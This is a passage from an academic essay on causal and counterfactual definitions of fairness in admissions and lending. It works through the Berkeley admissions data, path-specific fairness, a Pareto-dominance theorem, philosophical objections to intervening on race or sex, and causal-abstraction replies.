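NIE = Σ_d P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = man) × [P(D = d | A = man) − P(D = d | A = woman)].

This comes to about 14 points, so the indirect pathway accounts for the whole gap. But the size of the direct effect depends on whose applications the analyst uses as weights. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get adjusted rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. With the men's applications as weights, the advantage for women grows to 7 points, because department A then gets more weight.

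All of these calculations fail if a hidden factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in, as the statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to an engineering department. Half of the men are well prepared, and the department admits those 50. All of the women are well prepared, because others don't dare to apply, and the department admits 50 of them too. The admission rates are equal, but the department admits every well-prepared man and only half of the well-prepared women.

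*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for hidden factors of this kind and concludes that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from the available data. The figures are compatible with no direct effect in any department, but also with very large ones. The paper's bounds on the direct effect in department A range from about 80 points in women's favour to 84 points in men's, because nobody knows how that department would have treated people who applied elsewhere.

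### Free choice or social pressure

Even if no committee treated women differently, the indirect effect remains. Whether it is unfair depends partly on why women applied where they did. Kusner and colleagues discuss Berkeley in an appendix and judge the gap acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department. In their words, "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" produced the difference. They wrote a version of counterfactual fairness to match, which holds the variables outside the unfair pathways at their observed values in both worlds. For Berkeley it requires

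P(Ŷ_{A←a, D←d}(U) = y | D = d, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, D←d}(U) = y | D = d, A = a).

A predictor that meets this condition may use an applicant's choice of department, even though her sex influenced it, but may not respond to her sex in any other way. The same four researchers repeated the assumption of free will in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). Silvia Chiappa also treated the pathway through department choice as fair in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). She defined a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different along the unfair pathways only.

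Two years later Chiappa considered the opposite case. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, suppose that women apply to some departments less often because society openly or covertly discourages them. The pathway through department choice then becomes unfair, as well as the direct one. Their graph also includes qualifications Q, which sex may influence and which they leave as a fair pathway. The path-specific effect for a woman along the two unfair pathways is

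PSE = Σ_{q,d} P(Y = 1 | A = man, q, d) × P(q | A = woman) × P(d | A = man) − P(Y = 1 | A = woman).

The formula sets A to "man" along unfair pathways and to "woman" along all others. If only the direct pathway is unfair, the term for the department changes back to P(d | A = woman).

This choice can reverse the verdict on a particular applicant. Suppose that a college admits people whose score is at least 62, and that committees deduct 1 point from women. Women also apply to departments that are 4 points higher on a scale of selectivity, and each of those points lowers an applicant's score by half a point. A woman scores 60. If only the direct pathway is unfair, her corrected score is 61 and the college still rejects her. If the department pathway is unfair too, she gets back another 4 × ½ = 2 points and the college admits her at 63. Both calculations use the same graph, the same equations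 and the same facts about her. (Some critics would reject the graph itself, because they regard the expectations that steer women towards certain departments as part of what being a woman is, as a social status.)

### How far back the imagined change goes

Loftus (2023), in *It's About Time*, orders such choices by "temporal depth", or how far in the past the counterfactual world departs from ours. Sex and race are mostly settled early in life. Preparation comes later, then an outcome such as an exam result, and finally the decision. A shallow counterfactual changes only how the decision-maker responds to the attribute, for example by altering the name on a job application. A deeper one also changes the exam result, and a still deeper one changes the preparation behind it. Ordinary counterfactual fairness goes back to the attribute itself.

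A deeper counterfactual usually sets a stricter standard of fairness, because it removes the effects of more discrimination. Loftus concludes, in the abstract of a workshop version of the paper, that equality of opportunity "essentially justifies all disparities". That criterion compares only people with the same true outcome, so no cause of that outcome counts as unfair.

The deeper counterfactual is also harder to know. Loftus, following an old idea in philosophy, suggests that a counterfactual world should be as similar to the actual one as possible. If discrimination against a job applicant had stopped last year, her exam results might be much the same as they are now. If it had stopped generations ago, her schooling, her savings and the whole pool of applicants might be different, and people will disagree more about how. An employer can test for bias in the response to names by sending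 out matched applications, but nobody can run an experiment to find out how the last century would have gone without discrimination. Structural injustice accumulates over long periods, so the counterfactuals most relevant to it have the least evidence.

Loftus admits an exception to the rule that a predictor is fairer the further back it traces causes. A social group may be more exposed to something that causes disease, such as polluted air. Suppose this exposure adds 2 points to each member's risk score, and a hospital offers screening to people who score 7 or more. A member who would have scored 6 without the pollution scores 8. A counterfactually fair predictor that goes back to the group attribute can use only the 6, so the hospital does not screen her. The correction hides a need for screening that the injustice created. Loftus thinks a path-specific criterion that lets the exposure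 count may be fairer here. Removing the effect of an injustice helps a person when the decision rewards good results, as with exam scores, but harms her when the decision directs help to people who are badly off, as with screening.

Temporal depth also explains why Kusner and colleagues want the protected attributes to include their own causes, such as a mother's race. Adding her race removes a proxy that would otherwise be allowed under their lemma, and it also changes how much harm the counterfactual captures. Suppose that a student loses 2 points on a test because teachers expect less of Black pupils, and another 3 because lenders refused her mother a mortgage because of her race, which left the family poorer. Changing only the student's race restores 2 points, since her mother's history stays the same, while changing her mother's race restores all 5. If the analyst also protects the grandparents'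 race, the district where they lived becomes an effect of a protected attribute, and the lemma no longer justifies a lender's use of it. However, the rule doesn't specify how far back to go. It applies to every cause of race in the graph, and the analyst decides how many generations the graph contains.

### A theorem about the cost of causal fairness

Choosing a pathway also affects the people the decision is meant to help. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that for policies satisfying common causal fairness criteria, there is almost always an available alternative that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer.

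In their main example, a college can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only certain facts x about each one, namely race and a test score. A policy d(x) gives the probability of admitting an applicant with those facts. Stakeholders want students who will graduate, and may also want more students from an under-represented group. The value they place on admitting someone is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1[belongs to the target group],

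where the last factor equals 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight a stakeholder gives to diversity. More generally, the theorem covers any set of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy that keeps within the same number of places has a higher expected value for every one of these stakeholders.

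The theorem states that this is true, for almost every distribution of applicants, of any policy that satisfies one of the following criteria:

- Path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as the case where every pathway is unfair.
- Counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
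- Conditional principal fairness, which requires equal rates among applicants who are alike in chosen features and in whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected.

"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board. The proof assumes no interference, meaning that one student's admission does not affect whether another graduates. Each group must contain applicants worth admitting, and if a criterion compares people who share certain features, those features must take finitely many values. Utilities must vary smoothly across applicants, without large clumps at the same value. For path-specific fairness, this must hold jointly for utilities in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

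The proof relies on the fact that a policy that is not dominated must rank the applicants in each group by their value and admit everyone above a cut-off, which may differ between groups. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. A causal criterion usually imposes more conditions than that one choice can satisfy, except by coincidence, and after a slight change in the pool of applicants the conditions would no longer be met.

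Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this by simulating a college that admits half of its 100,000 applicants. A third of the applicants belong to the target group, whose members have fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers both their preparation and their test scores. For each criterion, the researchers computed the best policy that satisfied it when λ was ¼. In every case, a different policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. This was true even of counterfactual predictive parity, a weaker criterion to which the general theorem does not always apply.

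Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness had the most extreme result, since both required a lottery in which every applicant had the same 50 per cent chance of admission. Path-specific fairness required this even though it allowed effects through preparation and blocked only the pathway from race through educational opportunities to the test score, which might represent access to test coaching. Both definitions require each applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, that average can be high enough only if all of those people have the same chance as she does. If she might have had any test score in the other group, this covers everyone in that group. The other members of her own group must then have the same chance too, because theirs must equal an average taken over that group.

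A second, more general theorem shows that if a change of race could turn any observed score into any other, a fair policy can depend only on facts that race does not influence along the unfair pathways. If the college in the example also knew applicants' ages, and age had nothing to do with race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

### What a defender can answer

The lottery disappears if the effect of race on the score is the same for everyone. In the earlier score example, being in the disadvantaged group lowers each student's score by exactly 2 points, so a college can be counterfactually fair by setting its cut-off 2 points lower for that group. It then admits the most able students in both groups. The smoothness assumption of the main theorem also excludes this case. Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that such constant effects are probably rare, and they must be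 right about structural injustice, because bad schools do not lower every pupil's score by the same amount.

A better answer is that the lottery results partly from the college's limited information. In the simulation, graduation depends on preparation, which the college cannot observe, so it relies on a test that mixes preparation with access to coaching. If the college could observe preparation, it would be allowed to admit the best-prepared applicants, since the criterion treats effects through preparation as fair. That policy would also produce the most graduates, so no alternative could dominate it. A defender can therefore take the lottery as a reason to collect better information before making decisions, though this does not help a college that has to decide with the data it has.

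A defender can also object that the stakeholders in the class all rank the applicants within a group in the same way. Some people may rank them differently, for example by preferring a student with a modest score from a very poor school to a higher-scoring student in the same group from a rich school. The class also excludes people who think that a college wrongs an applicant by penalising her for the effects of racism, whatever the effect on graduation rates. For them, the theorem shows that respecting a right means giving up some other benefit. It does not show how much is lost. The alternative policy might be better by a large or a tiny amount, and a college that accepted approximate fairness might avoid much of the loss.

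These replies limit the theorem's relevance to people who judge admissions by their results, but they do not refute it. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that decision-makers state the outcomes they value and choose the policy that best achieves them. This still requires causal knowledge about the effects of admitting people, and agreement on how much to value diversity.

### Pathways and structure

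A causal model separates pathways, so it can locate a disadvantage more precisely than a comparison of rates can. The 14-point gap at Berkeley could have come from biased committees, unequal schooling or pressure on women to choose certain subjects. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the last two lie outside the admissions office. An analyst who has measured the pathways can identify which institutions would have to change.

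But every pathway here runs from one applicant's sex to her own admission, and each department's admission rate is taken as given. Women were admitted to Berkeley at a lower rate than men because they applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The university could have narrowed the gap by funding more places in those departments, even if every woman had applied to the same department as before. No individual applicant's sex affects those funding decisions, so they lie on none of the pathways, even if officials neglected the departments because women preferred them. Treating the department pathway as unfair compensates women for applying to crowded departments but doesn't add places there.

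People may agree on the facts about whether and how much social pressure influenced women's choices, yet disagree on the moral question of whether the resulting gap is unfair. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that cultural conditions might have influenced the choice of department but still called the outcome acceptable, whereas Oneto and Chiappa consider the pathway unfair under such conditions. Oneto and Chiappa add that a pathway may be only partly fair, and that deciding how fair it is requires "careful ethical and sociological considerations".

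The moral judgement also has two parts, which the label "unfair pathway" does not distinguish. One is that people suffered a wrong somewhere along the pathway, and the other is that this particular decision-maker must not pass on the effects of that wrong. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an American company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, which excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The company had not created the inequality in schooling, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because it had not shown that the diploma was related to job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the company could have kept its rule, even though the schools would have been just as unequal.

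## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a causal model

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness both depend on an intervention on race or sex, and critics doubt that such an intervention makes sense. A person's race or sex is tied to names, clothes, neighbourhoods, schools, jobs and other people's expectations. If some of these are part of what race or sex is, then nobody can change a person's race or sex while keeping them all fixed, even hypothetically.

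### The modularity argument

The best-known version of this objection comes from *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), by Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology. They point out that computer scientists had published hundreds of papers on fairness between groups but had hardly discussed what a group is. Their argument uses two concepts. Modularity is the assumption that one causal mechanism can change without changing the others. A constitutive relation is one in which one thing is part of what another is, rather than its effect. An effect comes after its cause, as when a window breaks after someone throws a rock, but constituents exist at the same time as the thing they make up. For example, a water molecule is two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded in the right way.

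The argument has five steps:

1. A causal model needs modularity to separate the effects of sex. To find the direct effect of sex on admission, for example, an analyst changes the applicant's sex, holds her department fixed, and assumes that neither change disturbs the rest of the model.
2. In social life, sex is a status as well as a set of bodily features. Part of being a woman, in this sense, is that people expect women to prefer certain subjects and careers, and that women's choices do follow such a pattern.
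3. The model draws these patterns as effects of sex, at the ends of separate arrows, although they partly make up the status.
4. Nobody can change the constituents of something and be sure of keeping the same thing. Take one hydrogen atom away from a water molecule and what remains is a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently.
5. The intervention therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sex as a social status. At best it isolates a bodily trait, and a bodily trait alone could not explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong.

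Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with religion, because few people think being Catholic is a physical trait. Suppose a model has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the Pope's infallibility and belief in the resurrection. Modularity allows an intervention that sends every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturday instead of to Mass, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one person can abandon these practices and still count as a Catholic, like their imaginary example of a woman who rejects the Pope and has not attended Mass since she was six. But if all Catholics did the same, "Catholic" would mean something else, and there would be little reason to expect being Catholic to affect people's lives as it does now.

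The religious example combines two separate claims. The first is that some variables overlap in meaning, so setting one already partly sets another. This is a problem even for a counterfactual about one applicant. The second is that social mechanisms change when a practice changes on a large scale, which is mainly a problem for counterfactuals about whole societies. The second claim could be true even if no variables overlapped. If men did half of all unpaid care, employers would probably stop treating young women as a risk, whether or not care work is part of what being a woman means.

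In support of step 2, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination. It would have that wrongness if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. They conclude that such social arrangements must be part of any category that antidiscrimination law protects. This does not quite follow, because the steering could make the officer's decision worse even if it were an effect of having attached earlobes and not part of the category. The thought experiment supports the view that social facts explain why discrimination is wrong, but it does not show whether those facts are part of the category or effects of belonging to it.

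The meaning of changing a person's race or sex in a causal model therefore depends on what race or sex includes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" views of race as a social construction. On a thin view, society assigns race by appearance and ancestry alone, and this classification then shapes people's lives, so an analyst may draw schooling and income as effects of race. On a thick view, race itself includes social facts. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes a person's position in patterns of employment, insurance and housing, and Charles Mills listed seven criteria, among them ancestry, public awareness of that ancestry, culture and experience.

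The thick view seems to imply that people could change their race by moving house or enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that something can contribute to a person's race without being enough to change it. They add that thin views have trouble with people who pass as members of another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann need the thick view because their argument fails for any variable that is merely an effect of race or sex. They acknowledge that a full defence of the view would take another paper. The thick view is more plausible for some variables than for others. A name like Jamal plausibly carries part of the social meaning of being Black, but it would be odd to count a student's score on a law school entrance exam as part of her race.

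### Constitutive diagrams and a legal version of the objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want researchers to use formal models, and they propose diagrams of constitutive relations, which would map the practices, beliefs and regularities that make a category what it is. These relations have no order in time, so the diagram contains no mechanism that an analyst could switch off while everything else continued. It also leads to a different counterfactual. A causal analyst of the Berkeley case asks how many women the university would have admitted if they had put "male" on their forms, whereas someone using a constitutive diagram asks how the meaning of being a woman would change if people no longer thought of mathematics as a male subject.

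The second question suits structural injustice better because it is about how society is arranged, not one applicant's label. But the 2020 paper does not draw a constitutive diagram of race or sex, give a rule for deciding what counts as a constituent, or provide a method for calculating an answer. It is therefore unclear what evidence could show that such a diagram was wrong, and a court could not yet use one to decide a rejected applicant's case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that a complete diagram would not settle which ways of acting on a category are wrong without a moral theory.

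American courts often ask whether an employer would have treated someone the same if her race or sex had been different. In a 2020 case about sex, the Supreme Court described this kind of test as one where judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2018) had already rejected the underlying idea that discrimination is the effect of switching the race of otherwise identical people, neighbourhoods or schools. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race can be a treatment, in the experimental sense, only if changing it doesn't fundamentally change the person in other respects, and that a model which assumes this misrepresents both race and the wrong of racial discrimination. Her objection applies even when a disguise can change someone's apparent race. The title refers to a television sketch in which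 Eddie Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York disguised as a white man.

Her objection is strongest for neighbourhoods. An analyst who imagines a white district "otherwise identical" to a Black one has to decide whether it keeps the Black district's history of refused mortgages. Keeping that history makes the imagined district unlike most white districts, but removing it means the two are no longer otherwise identical.

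Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, go further and argue that counterfactual fairness seems to fit only biological essentialism, a view of race they consider discredited. Biological essentialists hold that nature divides humans into a few races with inherited features. Sceptics deny that races exist, which Kasirzadeh and Smart say leaves nothing to intervene on. Constructivists hold that history and power created races, and that the concept remains useful for fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense is real relative to a political purpose, so an analyst cannot vary it outside that purpose.

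This elimination is too quick. A sceptic who thinks races are a fiction can still ask what an employer who believes in them would have done with a different applicant. Constructivists say that society could have classified people differently, which suggests that counterfactuals about race make sense to them. Kasirzadeh and Smart also misdescribe the criterion when they write that everything except race stays the same. Their formula conditions on the person's actual race on one side and a different race on the other, so it compares two people with the same record, whereas the 2017 definition compares one person in two worlds and lets her record change. Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical advice does not depend on these points. They ask designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

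### Perceptions, bundles and signals

Kusner and colleagues answered part of this objection in their 2017 paper. They thought it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, according to Kasirzadeh and Smart, because experimenters can intervene on one aspect of it, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that nobody agrees on what a perception of race is. But an experimenter can discover that an applicant's name changes an employer's behaviour without a complete theory of what the employer perceived.

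A more serious problem is that perception at one moment cannot play the role that race plays in the paper's own law school model. In that model, race influences grades and test scores, which students build up over many years. To change that influence, an analyst would have to change how every teacher, neighbour and police officer had perceived the student, and how lenders had perceived her parents. A single intervention on perception does not do this. It fits the last step of a decision, when somebody reads an application, but there may be no perception of race to change when a program scores loan applicants from income and repayment history.

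The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) proposed replacing race with perceived race in causal studies generally. Mossé and colleagues object that perceived race has the same modularity problem. If names and universities are part of race, then perceptions of names and universities are presumably part of perceived race. They cite evidence collected by Hu that an impression of race from a name alone changes how people interpret a candidate's university, home town and work experience. This evidence is less damaging than it may seem, because experimenters who assign names at random still learn how much difference the name made, including any difference it made through the reader's view of the university. But they cannot claim to have isolated race and nothing else.

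Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since clarified their position in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They write that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. But they insist that every such test presupposes a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of fair treatment in light of it, and that studies of perceived race have rarely acknowledged either. They are demanding that researchers state these assumptions, which a defender of causal models can do.

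Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) suggested treating race as a "bundle of sticks", with components such as a name, a neighbourhood or a way of speaking. A researcher can change one component even though nobody can change the whole bundle. On this approach, racial discrimination occurs if any component causes worse treatment. This makes experiments possible, but it may count too much as discrimination. If work history is a stick in the bundle, then an employer who prefers experienced welders discriminates by race. The approach may also miss some discrimination, as Frye's birdcage illustrates. Suppose a landlord accepts applicants who have either a local guarantor or a long credit record, and members of one group tend to lack both. A member who has neither could get the flat by gaining either one. But if a member already has a guarantor, changing the credit record makes no difference, so a study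 that altered only credit records among such people would show no effect of credit.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), Naftali Weinberger keeps race in the model as a cause and treats things like names as signals of it. An experimenter who changes a name changes the signal as if race had changed, and so learns about race's effect along one path. On this account, whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. Mossé and colleagues take a comparison with smoking from an earlier discussion by Weinberger. It helps explain why being unable to change race does not by itself prevent us from studying its effects. No researcher may force people to smoke, but we can still learn what smoking does by comparing people who are alike in the relevant respects.

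The signal account satisfies modularity only if the signals are not constituents of race. Mossé and colleagues object that a model must then treat every related variable as a signal, including those an experimenter holds fixed, such as university and field of work, and that nothing would remain for race to consist of. The objection is strong against a model of a person's whole life, which counterfactual fairness usually needs, but weaker against an experiment with résumés. A résumé lists few attributes, and ones it omits, such as ancestry or treatment by the police, could still be constituents of race. Weinberger accordingly defends modularity only as an assumption for narrow experimental settings.

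### Fairness given the difference

Another reply accepts that race and sex affect almost everything about a person, and builds this into the comparison. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) take up the phrase "fairness given the difference", which Kohler-Hausmann used in a 2021 panel discussion. They distinguish changing a protected attribute with all else equal from also changing whatever else needs to change with it. Situation testing, an established legal method, holds all else equal. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, the tester finds the women and the men most like her in salary and bank balance, and checks whether the bank refused a larger share of the women. This comparison treats her salary as if her sex did not affect it.

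Alvarez and Ruggieri choose the second group differently. They use a causal model to estimate the salary and balance a woman would have had as a man, then look for men close to those figures. In their example, a woman earns $35,000 and has a balance of under $8,000. The model estimates that as a man she would earn $50,796 and have a balance of $13,852. The method compares many applicants similar to her with many similar to her male counterpart, so it can give a margin of error, which a comparison of just the two could not.

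A test of the new method used 5,000 simulated applicants. Being female lowered salaries by $15,000 on average, and lowered balances both directly and through salary. The bank refused 60.9 per cent of the women, and would have refused 38.7 per cent of them if they had been men. With 50 people in each group, ordinary situation testing flagged 5 per cent of the women as possible victims of discrimination, and the new method flagged 20 per cent. A direct check of counterfactual fairness flagged 22 per cent.

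These figures depend on a penalty that the researchers wrote into the data. For a real bank, they would have to estimate the penalty, and the number of cases would change with the estimate. The woman in the example is also a poor illustration of discrimination, because the simulated bank would refuse both her and her counterpart. It approves people whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000, and she reaches less than $75,000 and her counterpart about $120,000.

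The complaint that causal tests hold everything fixed except the label does not apply to this method, nor did it apply to counterfactual fairness before it, since both let salary change with sex. The modularity argument still applies to both, because each keeps a separate variable for sex, with salary as its effect. If a lower salary is part of women's social status, as a thick view might hold, then "given the difference" describes the aim well, but the model still wrongly represents the difference as an effect of sex rather than as part of that status.

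### Race as a high-level variable

Mossé, Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard accept, for the sake of argument, that race consists partly of social facts. They think critics and defenders both wrongly assume that all the relevant variables have to appear in a single causal model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail.

The paper illustrates the idea with a bird trained to peck at red things. In one model, a variable for the exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) determines whether the bird pecks. In a second model, a variable for the general colour (red or blue) determines this instead. An alignment, written τ, translates low-level values into high-level ones. Here τ maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. An alignment may merge many low-level values into one and may ignore some variables.

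Almost any rule could count as an alignment, so they require causal consistency as well. Take an intervention I in the low-level model, such as repainting a crimson ball cyan. One can carry it out there and translate the result, or translate the intervention first (red to blue) and carry it out in the high-level model. The alignment is causally consistent if both routes always lead to the same place:

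τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I).

Here P_low^I is the distribution of the low-level variables after the intervention, and P_high^τ(I) is the distribution of the high-level variables after the translated intervention. The bird satisfies this condition because it responds the same way to every shade of red. A bird that pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet would violate it, and "red" would then be a misleading summary of what makes that bird peck.

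Race is like "red" in this scheme. The low-level model contains attributes such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history. An alignment based on a theory of race maps combinations of these attributes to races. Changing a person's race means changing some of these attributes so that the alignment maps them to a different race. Race causes an outcome if such a change alters the outcome.

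Changing someone's race still requires changing some of its constituents. Mossé and colleagues consider this harmless, and for colours it plainly is. Nobody can turn a red ball blue without changing its shade, but this gives no reason to doubt that colour affects the bird. A problem arises only if one model contains both variables, with an arrow from "red" to "crimson". Changing the first would then change the second by definition, and an analyst would mistake this for a causal effect. With two models, modularity has to hold only within each one. In the high-level model, an employer's decision to call back an applicant does not alter the applicant's race. In the low-level model, an experimenter can change the name on a résumé and leave the work history alone. The alignment connects the two levels without a causal arrow.

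Under this solution, the high-level model can contain causes and effects of race but not its constituents. An analyst who counts neighbourhood as part of race can therefore no longer draw a pathway from race through neighbourhood to a loan and ask whether it is fair. Counting more features as part of race leaves fewer pathways to assess for path-specific fairness. The action step of counterfactual fairness also becomes ambiguous, because "set race to white" could mean many different changes to a person's life, and a predictor might treat some of them alike and others differently.

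### The résumé study

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, and also benefited more from a better résumé. Most people take this as evidence of racial discrimination, although the experimenters changed only names. To explain how the experiment reveals an effect of race, a single model would need variables for both race and names. This raises the modularity problem, because names may partly constitute race.

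Mossé and colleagues solve this with two alignments from the same low-level model. The first maps a person's attributes to her race. The second maps them to her résumé, and drops everything that is not on it. Nothing relevant gets lost in the second, because the employer sees only the résumé. Let Résumé₁ and Résumé₂ differ only in the name. Many different people could have had each résumé, and one race is the most common among the people who fit the first, and another among those who fit the second. Call these Race₁ and Race₂. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

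P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)).

The experiment measures the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is the effect of race.

Perfect consistency is unlikely. Suppose that employers call back 9 per cent of applicants with a white-sounding name, 6 per cent of those with a Black-sounding name, and 4 per cent of those who have a Black-sounding name and also attended a historically Black university. The alignment maps the first résumé to "white" and the other two to "Black". Changing only the name costs an applicant 3 points, while changing the name and the university costs 5, so "the effect of race" has no single value. Another version of the paper by Mossé and colleagues, which uses gender as its example, therefore allows an approximate match. The two routes may differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε,

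D(τ(P_low^I), P_high^τ(I)) < ε for every intervention I,

where D measures the distance between two distributions. If the high-level model gives Black applicants a callback rate of 5 per cent, halfway between the two low-level rates, the model is off by 1 point for each of the two résumés, and any ε above 0.01 will do.

The equation gives the condition the résumé study must meet to measure the effect of race, but it doesn't show that the study met it. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether changing only a name is consistent with the other ways of changing a person's race or gender. They mention the philosopher Tolbert's doubt that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much across different settings. If that doubt is right, an alignment that works for employers in one city might fail for landlords in the same city. Unlike the modularity argument, this doubt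 suggests an experiment, in which researchers would alter names, universities and addresses separately and in combination, and compare the results.

Even a consistent result would cover only one stage of a career. Mossé and colleagues cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who points out that résumé studies miss what happens in interviews, and that differences too small for them to detect can add up to large disadvantages. The study also takes the applicants' education and experience as given, although unequal schools and earlier job rejections may have shaped both.

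### What someone still has to choose

The proposal removes a logical obstacle, but its inventors concede that several moral judgements remain. Somebody has to choose the alignment, and people who disagree about what race or gender is will choose different ones. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 sex discrimination case, an employer had fired a gay man. Dissenting judges argued that his sex made no difference, because the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. They compared a gay man with a gay woman, which treats sexual orientation as separate from sex.

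An analyst could instead use a gender variable with four values: conforming man, conforming woman, nonconforming man and nonconforming woman. If being attracted to men makes a man nonconforming, then replacing him with a straight man changes his gender status, so the firing was gender discrimination. Consistency can partly support this choice, because a variable that groups together men whom employers treat very differently will predict badly. But facts about employers alone cannot determine which differences antidiscrimination law should cover.

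A second choice is how to combine unequal effects into one. In the example with the three résumés, the average penalty for being Black is 4 points and the largest is 5. Reporting the average assumes that the typical experience is what matters. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that this focus hides the people who fare worst, and that courts should understand sex discrimination by looking at Black women in particular. An analyst who follows her reasoning might report the 5 points, but would need to tolerate an error of 2 points for the Black applicants who attended other universities. How much error to tolerate depends partly on the analyst's purpose, since a broad claim about society may justify a looser standard than a claim about one firm.

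Finally, an experimenter has to choose whom to compare. A résumé for "Anne" that is otherwise the same as one for "Andrew" may describe an unusual woman, for example if both are engineers. That makes the comparison a poor way to learn about typical women, but a good one for someone who believes that female engineers deserve the same opportunities as male ones. An experimenter might also send a man and a woman to job interviews, both wearing skirts, to find out how employers treat men who break the rules about dress. In a single-level model, holding the skirt fixed would imply that clothing is separate from gender, which contradicts the reason for the experiment. In a two-level model, the experimenter can treat clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, because the choice of comparison is a separate decision.

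These choices are close to the theories that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann asked for, a sociological theory of race and a moral theory of fair treatment. Both sides now agree that every test of discrimination needs such theories, but they still disagree about whether a causal model is a good way to express them. On the overlap of variables, Mossé and colleagues have the better argument, provided that someone can specify the low-level attributes, but they set aside the possibility that race, class and gender constitute one another, with no more basic level beneath them.

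Their answer to the claim that social mechanisms change when practices do is less complete. In the résumé study, an experimenter changes one applicant's name, which is too small a change to affect the norms that connect names with races. Structural injustice concerns those norms and conditions. If people stopped associating the name Jamal with being Black, no applicant's résumé would change, but the alignment would, and employers might react to the name differently. Mossé and colleagues do distinguish worse treatment caused by a person's membership in a category from worse treatment caused by the norms behind the category. The first is a counterfactual about a person in a fixed society. The second is close to what a constitutive diagram was supposed to capture, but a model of one applicant contains no equation for how those norms arise or persist.

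The two counterfactuals can give different answers about the same person. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?*, a workshop paper that draws on disability studies, warns that causal measures can go wrong where racism pressures people to assimilate. Suppose a Black applicant uses a white-sounding name because she expects employers to reject her under her real one, and she gets the interview. Changing her race in the model might not change the name on her application or the employer's reply, so the employer would pass the test. But in a society without racism, she would have applied under her own name. To represent that difference, an analyst has to change the conditions under which she acted, and can do so without changing her race.

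## Counterfactuals that change circumstances and leave the person's group fixed

Two proposals test fairness by changing circumstances while keeping a person's race or sex fixed. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what would have to be different for a rejected applicant to succeed if her group stayed the same. Loi and colleagues, who compared the two policing systems, ask whether the facts an institution relies on would still be informative in a society without structural injustice.

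### Different starting conditions

A backtracking counterfactual keeps every causal mechanism and explains a different outcome by different starting conditions. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, give the example of a factory in which one stop signal has halted two production lines, and ask whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention that forces line A to run leaves the signal on, so line B stays still. This answer describes the effect of tampering with line A. A backtracking reading instead considers how things could have gone differently by themselves. Line A could then only have kept running if there had been no signal, so line B would have kept running as well.

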